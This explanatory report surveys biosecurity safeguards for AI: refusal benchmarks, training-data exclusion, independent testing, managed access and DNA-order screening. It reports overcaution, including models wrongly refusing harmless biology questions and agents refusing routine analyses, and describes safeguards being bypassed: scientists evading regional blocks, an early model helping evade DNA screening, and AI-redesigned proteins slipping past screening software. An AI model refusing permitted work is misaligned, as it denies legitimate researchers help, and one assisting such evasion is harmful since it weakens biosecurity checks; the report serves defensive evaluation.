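These scores can change quickly. In the few weeks when Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, the share of high-risk questions refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can weaken protection for everyone as easily as it can strengthen it, so a test at release is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will work six months later.

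BioTIER doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. A model fails if it answers a dangerous question, whether the answer is accurate or useless. The benchmark also uses single, direct questions in English, so a high score doesn't show that a model would withstand a determined user.

The results show that one careful company can achieve little by itself. The least cautious model answered 95.2% of the high-risk questions in most attempts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability. The case for strict refusals is therefore strongest for the most capable models, because a user they refuse can't get equally good help elsewhere, though that may be true for only a few months.

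### The cost of refusing ordinary biology

Almost everyone who asks an AI model about biology has a good reason. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million biology questions, 100 of which are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 legitimate questions, which would be about 99% of all the questions it blocks.

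Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of BioTIER's high-risk questions than any other model tested, but it also wrongly refused the largest share of harmless ones, nearly one in four. These mistakes were concentrated in the ten of 24 harmless themes that are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so the result doesn't mean that the model refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. However, people who work on biosafety or vaccines may well ask about such themes every day, so the wrong refusals heavily affect some of the people who protect the public.

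The trade-off is less severe for some models than others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, the share of harmless questions it answered barely changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This finding is OpenAI's own and covers many subjects besides biology.

AI agents seem worse at telling hazardous work from routine work, and an agent that refuses a lot of work isn't necessarily good at recognising danger. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers and 46 fictional projects that concealed a hazard. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine analyses, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous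 projects.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that overall refusal rate is a poor way to rank models. They wrote 47 groups of three research requests, each group keeping the same task while the biological risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use. A well-tuned model would refuse more often as the risk rose. A model that refused all three equally often would be reacting to the type of task rather than the risk.

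A developer can also set different limits for different users. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it has approved. That model refused 9.4% of the questions in OpenAI's biorisk test, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that the two models have identical weights, so the difference comes from how OpenAI runs them.

### Why biological AI tools rarely refuse

Chatbot users describe what they want in words, which often hint at their purpose. But users of biological AI tools typically enter a DNA sequence or a protein structure, and a vaccine designer and an attacker could enter the same one. It is also hard to say what a dangerous output would look like. The Frontier Model Forum says this is why refusal remains only a theoretical option for these tools.

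A general-purpose model that operates the tool for the user is a partial exception, because it receives the request in words and can refuse it. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on a series of dual-use protein design tasks involving biological AI tools, and the model refused most of them at high rates. However, some of its refusals still contained useful parts of the answer. This safeguard also doesn't apply to people who run the tool themselves.

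### Data exclusion in Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of biological AI tools have therefore concentrated on what a model learns. Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data, rather than only those that infect humans. This protects crops and livestock as well as people, but it makes the model less useful to someone studying a plant disease.

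EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the smaller, openly released version of its protein model ESM3. It removed viral proteins from the training data, along with proteins from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. ESM3 can also respond to keywords that describe a protein's function, so the company removed keywords related to viruses and toxins. It wanted to weaken the model in these areas and preserve its performance elsewhere.

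*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether exclusion works. It introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures three abilities related to viruses.

The test of sequence modelling measures how well a model predicts each letter of a viral genome from the letters before it. It uses more than ten million genetic sequences from viruses found in people. The score is called perplexity:

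perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(letter i, given the earlier letters))

Here N is the number of letters and p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that guessed blindly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1. A lower perplexity means the model is better at predicting the viruses' sequences.

The mutation test checks whether a model can predict how changes to a virus's proteins affect their function. Wei and colleagues compared models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements from 16 experiments. A score of 0 means no relationship between the two rankings, and 1 means a perfect match. Evo 2 scored an average of 0.034, so it had almost no ability to predict these effects. ESM 2, an earlier protein model whose developers hadn't excluded these viruses, did considerably better.

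For virulence, Wei and colleagues compared predictions with the dose of each influenza virus that killed half the mice in an experiment. This test has only 369 examples, all from one type of influenza and one strain of mouse, so it is the narrowest of the tests. Its results may not apply to other viruses or to people.

All three are indirect measures of the danger that matters, since a model could do well on them and still be unable to design a working virus. They are more useful for checking whether exclusion has removed the knowledge a developer wanted removed.

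Evo 2 remained useful outside the excluded viruses. Wei and colleagues chose it for their study partly because it performs strongly on a wide range of other tasks, and the Evo family could still design working bacteriophages. Excluding the data may still have weakened the model's performance elsewhere. Measuring that effect would require training a second copy of the model on all the data and comparing the two.

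Wei and colleagues also found that people who have an open-weight model can partly undo data exclusion.

### The developers' reply, and possible remedies

Developers of general-purpose models don't claim that excluding data from training is enough. The Frontier Model Forum says they generally use several layers of protection, and it acknowledges that dangerous abilities can arise from combinations of harmless data. It also notes that knowledge about pathogens helps people develop vaccines, so removing more data isn't always better.

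There is still a good argument for exclusion. A model released without an ability is safer in the hands of a novice, who may not have the skill to restore that ability. Wei and colleagues note that exclusion has also proved more robust in language models than safeguards added after training. Exclusion may be one of the few protections available for an open-weight model, which has no host to run classifiers or monitor accounts.

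Chan and colleagues describe several ways to strengthen safeguards inside AI models. One is unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove selected knowledge from a finished model. The Forum considers this experimental and warns that it may be easy to reverse. Other researchers are working on ways to lock a model's weights so that a dangerous ability is harder to restore. Chan and colleagues also discuss using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to check whether an ability is gone or only hidden.

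None of these fixes is dependable yet. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its tool can keep the weights private and offer access through an API.

### Self-testing and independent evaluation

A developer can test its own model earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else. It can test during training, switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and fix problems immediately. It can also pay for new test material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis.

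A developer has a financial interest in releasing its model, and outsiders can't easily check its work. Using somebody else's test only partly solves this problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its model refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk questions and came second out of 13 models, but eight versions of Claude had already scored above 90% in SecureBio's own, larger comparison.

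Independent evaluators have less to gain from a good result, but they depend on the access the developer gives them. In April 2026, SecureBio had one week with early versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off the biological filters at its API, so the evaluators could examine the model itself but couldn't tell how often the released product would refuse dangerous questions. Three of SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model and concluded that its refusals probably limited how much it could help novices, but that it might still help experts with sophisticated planning.

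OpenAI gave SecureBio better access for testing GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. The evaluators could compare these versions to determine what each layer of safeguards did.

The outside testers received access on 26 October and reported their preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA synthesis screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and it released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have had some protection. But that protection depended on one layer instead of the two OpenAI had intended, and the testers found this before release.

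Small differences in how people run a test can also affect the results. In October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on one of SecureBio's tests from 61.6% to 59.2%. The model had been able to search the web during the test, but the models it was compared with had not.

In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio objects that companies often decide what evaluators may test and have no obligation to act on what they find. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model that it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio does this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the requirement. Still, its GPT-6.2 report is a good example of what such testing can achieve.

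Developers should test their models continuously, and outside evaluators should repeat the most important tests on the version the public will use, with its safeguards on and off. These evaluators also need access after release because safeguards can change within weeks.

### What a small academic group can do before release

A university group that has built a protein model can't afford a team to monitor accounts day and night. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, nevertheless recommends some of OpenAI's practices to academic developers as well as companies. These practices include assessing the risk before there is definitive evidence of danger and inviting outsiders to test the model. NTI also recommends continuous monitoring, but this is realistic only if somebody hosts the model.

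A group can best build safeguards into a model before training, by listing the data it plans to use and leaving out data on any dangerous viruses that its research doesn't require. This adds little to the cost of training, whereas removing the knowledge afterwards is difficult. A group that builds on someone else's model should find out what the original developers excluded and respect those limits.

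After training, the group can run the parts of BioRiskEval that suit its model. The mutation test works for both protein and DNA models and needs no laboratory. If the group has built a chatbot or an agent, it can ask SecureBio for access to BioTIER, which is available to developers and verified biosecurity researchers. A biosecurity specialist from outside the group should review the results, because the people who built a model may not know which of its abilities are worrying.

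A model that predicts the stability of detergent enzymes probably needs no more than a short written assessment. A group whose model performs well on dangerous human viruses should delay releasing the weights. It can still publish a paper, share the model with a few known collaborators and look for an organisation that could host it.

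## The case for controlling access to data and tools

An AI model's filters and usage logs work only while someone controls who has the model and can monitor how they use it. Leaving data out of a model's training data also protects for longer when those data are hard to get elsewhere.

People who favour controlling access want to know who users are before giving them data or tools. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In December 2025 the institute called open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", and it also got past the safeguards of every system it tested. A host that knows its users can at least investigate when a safeguard fails.

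These checks are still uncommon. Marshall and colleagues noted in July 2026 that other fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody had done so systematically for AI and biosecurity. Chan and colleagues also list inconsistent customer checks by cloud and computing companies as a current gap.

### What a developer can share

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is the most detailed plan for these tools. It starts by separating a tool into its code, training data and weights, because a developer can release one without the others.

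The code alone is often enough for other scientists to judge a new method, but the model can't make useful predictions until it is trained. Someone with the code and the trained weights has the finished model. A skilled person without the weights can still train an equivalent model from the code and the data, given enough computing power, so withholding only the weights protects a tool only if it is very expensive to train.

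With an API, the host can watch for unusual patterns of use, such as a very large number of requests. An API also helps scientists who lack powerful computers or programming skills, so a hosted tool may reach more people than one that anybody can download. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

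### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk and ask more of users at higher levels. At each level above the first, they ask less of someone who uses a tool through an API than of someone who wants the whole model.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who can have the whole model | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
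| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or genetic sequence, without laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

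To choose a level, a developer first checks the tool against a list of possible misuses. The list covers eight kinds of tool, including those that design proteins, predict the properties of pathogens and plan experiments. The developer then considers three factors that could raise the level: whether the tool uses new experimental data, whether it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across many organisms.

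A full assessment would also include how likely it is that someone could use the tool to cause harm. Judging this requires knowledge of biological weapons that most developers don't have, so Carter and Butchello offer the list as a starting point. There are no established best practices for assigning levels, as they acknowledge, so two careful developers could easily put the same tool at different levels.

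A tool's level can also change after its release. NTI's example at level 2 has a low rating partly because nobody has tested the model's results in a laboratory. The bacteriophage experiment was a successful test of this kind, and it came after Evo's developers had made the model public. By NTI's criteria, an experiment like that could raise a model's level when it is too late to restrict access. Developers should therefore consider likely future experiments when they choose a level.

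### What users have to show

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number, which software can check automatically, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address is usually enough, but the host can also accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation.

Users who must give a reason for access face closer checks. The host confirms their identity by phone, video call or government identification. It also checks their publications, conference record or employer's public information to confirm that they belong to the scientific community. They must complete a course on preventing misuse if a suitable one exists.

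For the strictest access, the host reviews the specific project. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional support, or contact a colleague who knows about the work. DNA suppliers run similar checks on customers, and often more thorough ones for risky orders.

Licence terms also depend on the level. Anyone can share a level 1 tool under an ordinary open-source licence, while people who receive a level 2 tool can pass it on only to other identifiable, legitimate users. Licences for levels 3 and 4 should forbid further sharing, and developers may want a signature instead of a click on "I agree". A licence can't stop anyone from copying a file, so much of its value depends on knowing who signed it.

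### Two applicants for a gene-therapy model

NTI's level 3 example is a model that designs variants of the adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus, which can stop the treatment from working, so the model designs variants that avoid this immunity. Avoiding immunity would be worrying in a dangerous virus, but this model is unlikely to work for other viruses, so NTI gives it a medium rating.

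Suppose a doctoral student at a university hospital wants to design a few variants through the API. The host sends a confirmation message to her university address and checks that the hospital has a legitimate interest in such tools. She can then start work without giving a reason. If she later submits thousands of requests overnight, the host can run further checks or ask her to explain the requests.

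A bioengineer at a small company wants the weights to retrain the model on the company's own measurements. He goes through the same checks as the student, and then the host calls him by video and looks up his publications and the company's work. He explains why he needs the model, takes a training course if there is one, and signs a licence that forbids him from sharing it. The host can't see what he does after the download, and the extra checks partly make up for that.

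The bioengineer may not need the weights, because some APIs let users adapt a model with their own data while the weights stay with the host. If that is enough for his project, he can have the same kind of access as the student, and the host can monitor the retraining. On a good application form, users would explain what they want to do before listing the files they want.

If the model were at level 4, the student would face the same checks the bioengineer faces here and would also have to document a specific project.

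### Sorting pathogen data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues would put controls earlier, on the data developers need to train a worrying tool. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels classify data by what an AI model could learn from it. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Data level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None, though monitoring is optional |
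| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Advance screening, with the strictest monitoring |

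The higher levels cover only viruses, so level 0 would include data about bacteria and toxins, some of which are dangerous. The taxonomy therefore protects mainly against viral pandemics.

The controls would also apply only to new data, so the viral genomes already in public databases would remain open. This makes the proposal easier to carry out but limits what it can achieve at level 1, where a lot of data is already public. The controls would probably do more at levels 3 and 4, because measuring how a virus behaves takes costly experiments and specialist skills.

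The taxonomy assumes that cells and animals are too complex for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think that the most worrying data are those linking genes to behaviour. The assumption might be wrong, because several existing models predict how well viruses reproduce and spread using only genetic sequences. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, much of the important data will already be public and the taxonomy's levels will need revising. Researchers can test the assumption by training similar models with and without each kind of data.

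If the assumption holds, controls on data could allow more openness elsewhere. A developer would have less reason to withhold a model's weights if people couldn't easily get the data needed to make it dangerous.

### How secure research environments and data tracking work

Scientists could still use the most sensitive data, but they would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that runs their analysis where the data is stored. In England, researchers already use one called OpenSAFELY to study health records.

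A researcher would ask the operator to approve her, her institution and her project. She would sign an agreement on how she could use the data and log in with at least two proofs of identity. She would then send her code to an isolated computer that holds the data, and the system would record each job. A reviewer would check any results for dangerous sequences or instructions before they left the system. She might take away a graph or a table of averages, but the raw data and the weights of any model she trained on the most hazardous data would stay inside.

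Data at the lower levels could leave the provider, so the provider would have to track them. A log would show who opened or changed a file, and cryptographic signatures would make the log hard to alter. Software could flag a sudden large download, especially by someone about to leave their job. It could do this without reading the scientist's work. Providers could also limit how much each person downloads in a day.

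A provider could hide a unique mark in each copy of the data and use it to trace a leak. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such marks are hard to keep intact when people edit the data or use it in a laboratory. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour also needs a good record of normal behaviour, or it will flag too many innocent scientists.

Secure environments have worked well for health research, but not yet for training large AI models. For that, these environments would need a lot of secure computing power, which a small laboratory couldn't afford. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

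They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for scientists with either private funding or government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The deadline is meant to prevent the delays scientists have experienced with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Researchers could appeal decisions to an independent body.

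### Asking institutions to vouch for their scientists

A small developer may struggle to judge whether a stranger is a genuine scientist. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving much of this job to universities, companies and other research institutions. The idea comes from the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for signs of money laundering. Because current methods can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, the paper favors checking whether the person designing it is trustworthy.

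The proposal has three tiers. In the first, a scientist applies through an institution that the host trusts. The institution confirms who the scientist is, approves the planned use and checks government lists of banned people and organisations. An independent researcher can find an institution to sponsor them.

The second tier checks the designs that users produce. Suppose a scientist who said he was developing a flu vaccine generates a design similar to a flu protein. The host may hold the design for review, but the scientist's stated purpose explains it. The same design would need more explanation if it came from someone who said she was studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy.

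In the third tier, the host looks for suspicious patterns over a longer period. Software can flag these patterns, but a person should decide whether to suspend an account. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its staff.

NTI's plan has the host check each user, whereas this one makes the user's employer share the blame for a bad decision. Employers know their staff better than a software host does. But they also benefit from their staff's research, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against leaving decisions about pathogen data entirely to institutions that oversee their own work. Hosts could accept an employer's word for low and medium risks and do their own checks for the highest.

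Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions they have banned, so that someone who loses access to one tool can't move to another. With shared lists, a mistaken ban could damage a scientist's whole career. Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each host, but hosts should agree on a common process before they share lists.

They acknowledge that their system can't control models that people run themselves. It would also have trouble stopping a government that set up a fake research institution, or a genuine scientist who misused a tool slowly and carefully. The comparison with banks is better evidence that millions of people will tolerate identity checks than that the checks stop determined criminals.

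### Trusted-access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give selected biologists more help than they give the public. OpenAI does this mainly through GPT-Rosalind, a line of biology models. One of them, GPT-Rosalind-6, refuses fewer questions than the public model.

In May 2026, OpenAI started a programme for people who work on defences against disease. OpenAI said in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that the institutions responsible for these defences need tools as powerful as the threats they face. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes the programme's two tracks. One pays for approved developers to build tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks. The other gives access to selected US government agencies and allied partners.

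Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams can apply to use OpenAI's life sciences model, as can small and medium-sized teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Their projects must have a clear public benefit and use AI to speed up or expand defensive research. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States and two organisations using the model for DNA screening.

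These rules are closest to NTI's level 4, because applicants have to describe a particular project. They suit a small number of expert teams, but they would exclude a biologist with an ordinary question that the public model wrongly refuses. OpenAI widened access in October 2026, when *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. Someone applies on behalf of each laboratory.

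The UK government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab the same month. In the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, along with trusted access and technical support.

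Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to" provide trusted access to its models, a weaker commitment than the other two companies made. The British company Basecamp Research will provide its biological models and expertise.

The lab could make trusted access fairer by sharing these models with smaller British laboratories that lack contacts at the AI companies. But the companies still decide who qualifies for their programmes, and they mostly contribute credits for their own products. The lab will need to be free to choose a competitor's model, or an open one, when that would work better.

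### Scientists who got round Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* summarises the report's five biological cases, which involved infectious diseases and toxins. The users were working scientists who had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Over 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning.

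Anthropic couldn't tell whether the scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company chose to be cautious because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. The cases are therefore evidence that scientists evaded the company's restrictions, but not that any of them were trying to make a weapon.

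None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That would be expected if their stricter safeguards were working, but Fable 5 came out only a few months before the period ended, so people also had less time to misuse it.

The cases show that an affiliation is weak evidence that a project is safe. A working scientist could probably pass NTI's first check and might well pass the second. One user wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. If the application had succeeded, the scientist could have used the grant as evidence that the project was genuine. The host would still have needed someone with biosecurity expertise to judge whether it was safe.

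Hosts should therefore ask users of high-risk tools what they plan to do, and compare this with what they do. Research plans often change, so a discrepancy won't prove bad intentions. The host could pause the most sensitive functions and ask for an explanation while the scientist continues with other work. At present, a scientist whose project alarms a company may simply lose their account.

A scientist with a harmless project may have no approved way to use an AI model if she lives in a blocked region. If she hides her location, she looks much like someone with worse intentions. A supervised route for scientists in blocked regions would make a false location a more useful warning sign, because people with good reasons for using the model would have less need to hide where they are. AI companies may have legal or security reasons not to offer such a route. In that case, they should treat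 a false location as weak evidence about the purpose of the research.

### Openness, fairness and cost

Many biologists object that science depends on sharing. Most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a developer who restricts access may have fewer places to publish. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back.

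Managed access can still let reviewers examine a tool and other scientists repeat the work. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept both purposes as good reasons for access whenever possible. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) have already announced tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA screening, because some of the material could help people avoid the screening. *Science* published the study, so at least one leading journal will accept a paper without full public release of its data and tools.

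The IBBIS arrangement controls access to one collection of sensitive research material, whereas Know Your Scientist would control ongoing use of a tool. The check before release matters most for a file, because someone can download and keep it, while checks on a hosted tool can continue for as long as the person uses it.

Fairness is a more serious problem, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in Ghana may have few publications and use an ordinary email address, though her work is as legitimate as an Oxford professor's. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to decide who gets access.

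Having a person review every application takes time. If a host received 2,000 applications a year and spent half an hour on each, it would need 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of one person's full-time work. Software could approve the easy cases and leave the rest to people, as long as it never rejected anyone by itself. Hosts should also publish approval rates and waiting times by country and type of institution, so outsiders can see whether the process is fair.

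Even a fair process may deter some scientists. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some people might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists abroad may also be reluctant to use a platform run by the US government. An independent host that collects only the information it needs would be easier to trust.

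Hosting also costs money, which a university group may not have after its grant ends. Somebody has to pay for the computers, maintain the software, check users and answer their questions. Even the simple registration that NTI suggests for level 2 could lapse when the person responsible leaves. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and suggest that several tools could share one platform. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to building a shared platform for its own tools.

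Funders can keep this cost down by concentrating on risky tools. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and people can use most of the lower-level tools without giving their names. A funder with a small budget should pay for secure hosting for tools at levels 3 and 4 before paying for registration at level 2.

Access controls cannot recall tools that are already public. Regulators also give developers mixed incentives. Chan and colleagues point out that the European Union partly exempts openly released general-purpose models from its rules, even though safeguards may be impossible to enforce on these models after release.

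Access controls can still limit what people can do after a tool has been released, because the developer can host the next version instead of releasing it. Hosting is most worthwhile when the new version was trained on data from unpublished experiments on dangerous viruses, because people with the old version can't use public data to give it the same ability.

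## The case for screening DNA orders

A DNA supplier can apply the same check to designs from a hosted model, an open-weight model or someone who used no AI.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to make something with it. Governments may also find it easier to agree on screening than on AI controls, because suppliers bear most of the cost of screening and AI developers bear very little.

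The main weakness of screening is that one careless supplier can undo the work of all the others. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) therefore set industry-wide targets. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for people with a good reason to use it.

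Screening began as a reaction to a scientific result. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a progression of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

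### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders the gene for a surface protein of a dangerous virus. The supplier's software measures how closely the sequence matches those in databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the US government's 2024 framework asked suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. This would make a dangerous section stand out even in a long, otherwise harmless order.

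A matching sequence isn't always dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, especially genes for basic jobs such as copying DNA. The 2024 framework allowed suppliers to exempt sequences that counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk.

The vaccine laboratory's order is a genuine match, so the supplier has to check who the customer is, where she works and what she plans to do with the gene.

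A staff member then considers the match and the customer together, and might look up the laboratory's publications, ask whether its biosafety committee has approved the work, or call the lead scientist. The supplier can then make the DNA, hold the order until it gets better answers, or refuse.

The supplier also keeps a record of the order, the customer and the reasons for its decision. If a dangerous sequence turns up years later, investigators can find out who bought it. Staff can also compare a new order with the customer's earlier ones.

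Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips screening may win the order. This is his main argument for making screening compulsory, and it is more persuasive because he would have to obey the rule himself.

### What the purchasing laboratory has to do

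A laboratory's first step is to choose a supplier that screens orders. Under the 2024 framework, many federally funded laboratories in the United States had to check that their supplier complied. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* listed the companies that had attested that they followed the rules. The November 2026 policy will instead require these laboratories to buy from certified suppliers. The duty also applies to subrecipients, so a university that passes part of a grant to a partner should make sure the partner knows about it.

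Before ordering a sequence of concern, the laboratory should write down what the sequence is, why the project needs it, who will handle it and which committee approved the work. A scientist who can't explain the order probably shouldn't place it. Most of the information will already be in a grant application or biosafety form, and having it ready could save days if the supplier asks questions.

The laboratory's responsibility continues after delivery. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends that anyone who passes on genetic material containing a sequence of concern verify that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. If the vaccine laboratory gives some of its viral gene to a group down the corridor, it should take the same steps the supplier took for the original order, though a short form and a check with the biosafety officer may be enough.

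A federally funded laboratory that ignores the new policy could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to build the rule into their purchasing software, so that researchers can't accidentally order from an uncertified company.

### How false alarms add to the reviewers' work

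Software can approve most orders by itself, but people have to look at the rest. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that anything close to a match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. The amount of work depends on the number of orders and on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless orders that the software flags:

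review hours = (harmless orders × false-alarm rate × hours per false alarm) + (orders with a sequence of concern × hours per check)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in 500 contains a sequence of concern, and that nearly all of these orders come from legitimate scientists. A reviewer has 120 hours a month to check flagged orders, and spends two hours on each one that contains a sequence of concern and half an hour on each false alarm.

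| Invented case: orders a month | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Review hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 290 | 3 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 450 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 1,450 | 13 |

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, review costs 54 cents per order at the lower false-alarm rate and $1.74 at the higher one, however many orders the supplier receives. Suppliers can afford that when a gene sells for $100, but if the price falls to $20, the higher figure is almost 9% of revenue. Gronvall similarly argued that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed.

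A supplier with too few reviewers can hire more, make customers wait or make its screening software less sensitive. The last option is the cheapest, and customers probably wouldn't notice. Outside testers should therefore check how the software works on real orders with the supplier's everyday settings.

### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of whether AI protein-design tools could get dangerous sequences past four screening programs. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some AI-redesigned sequences could evade the software in computer-based tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous if someone made them. The screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

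The updates made the screening tools less vulnerable. A separate laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggests that today's design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and escapes the updated software.

The Microsoft team and its partners then tested how short a piece of DNA could be before the updated software stopped recognising these designs (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They ran the same four companies' tools on 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them AI designs, and 1,036 harmless ones. They used pieces of eight lengths, from 200 nucleotides down to 25, and counted a sequence as detected if the software flagged at least one of its pieces.

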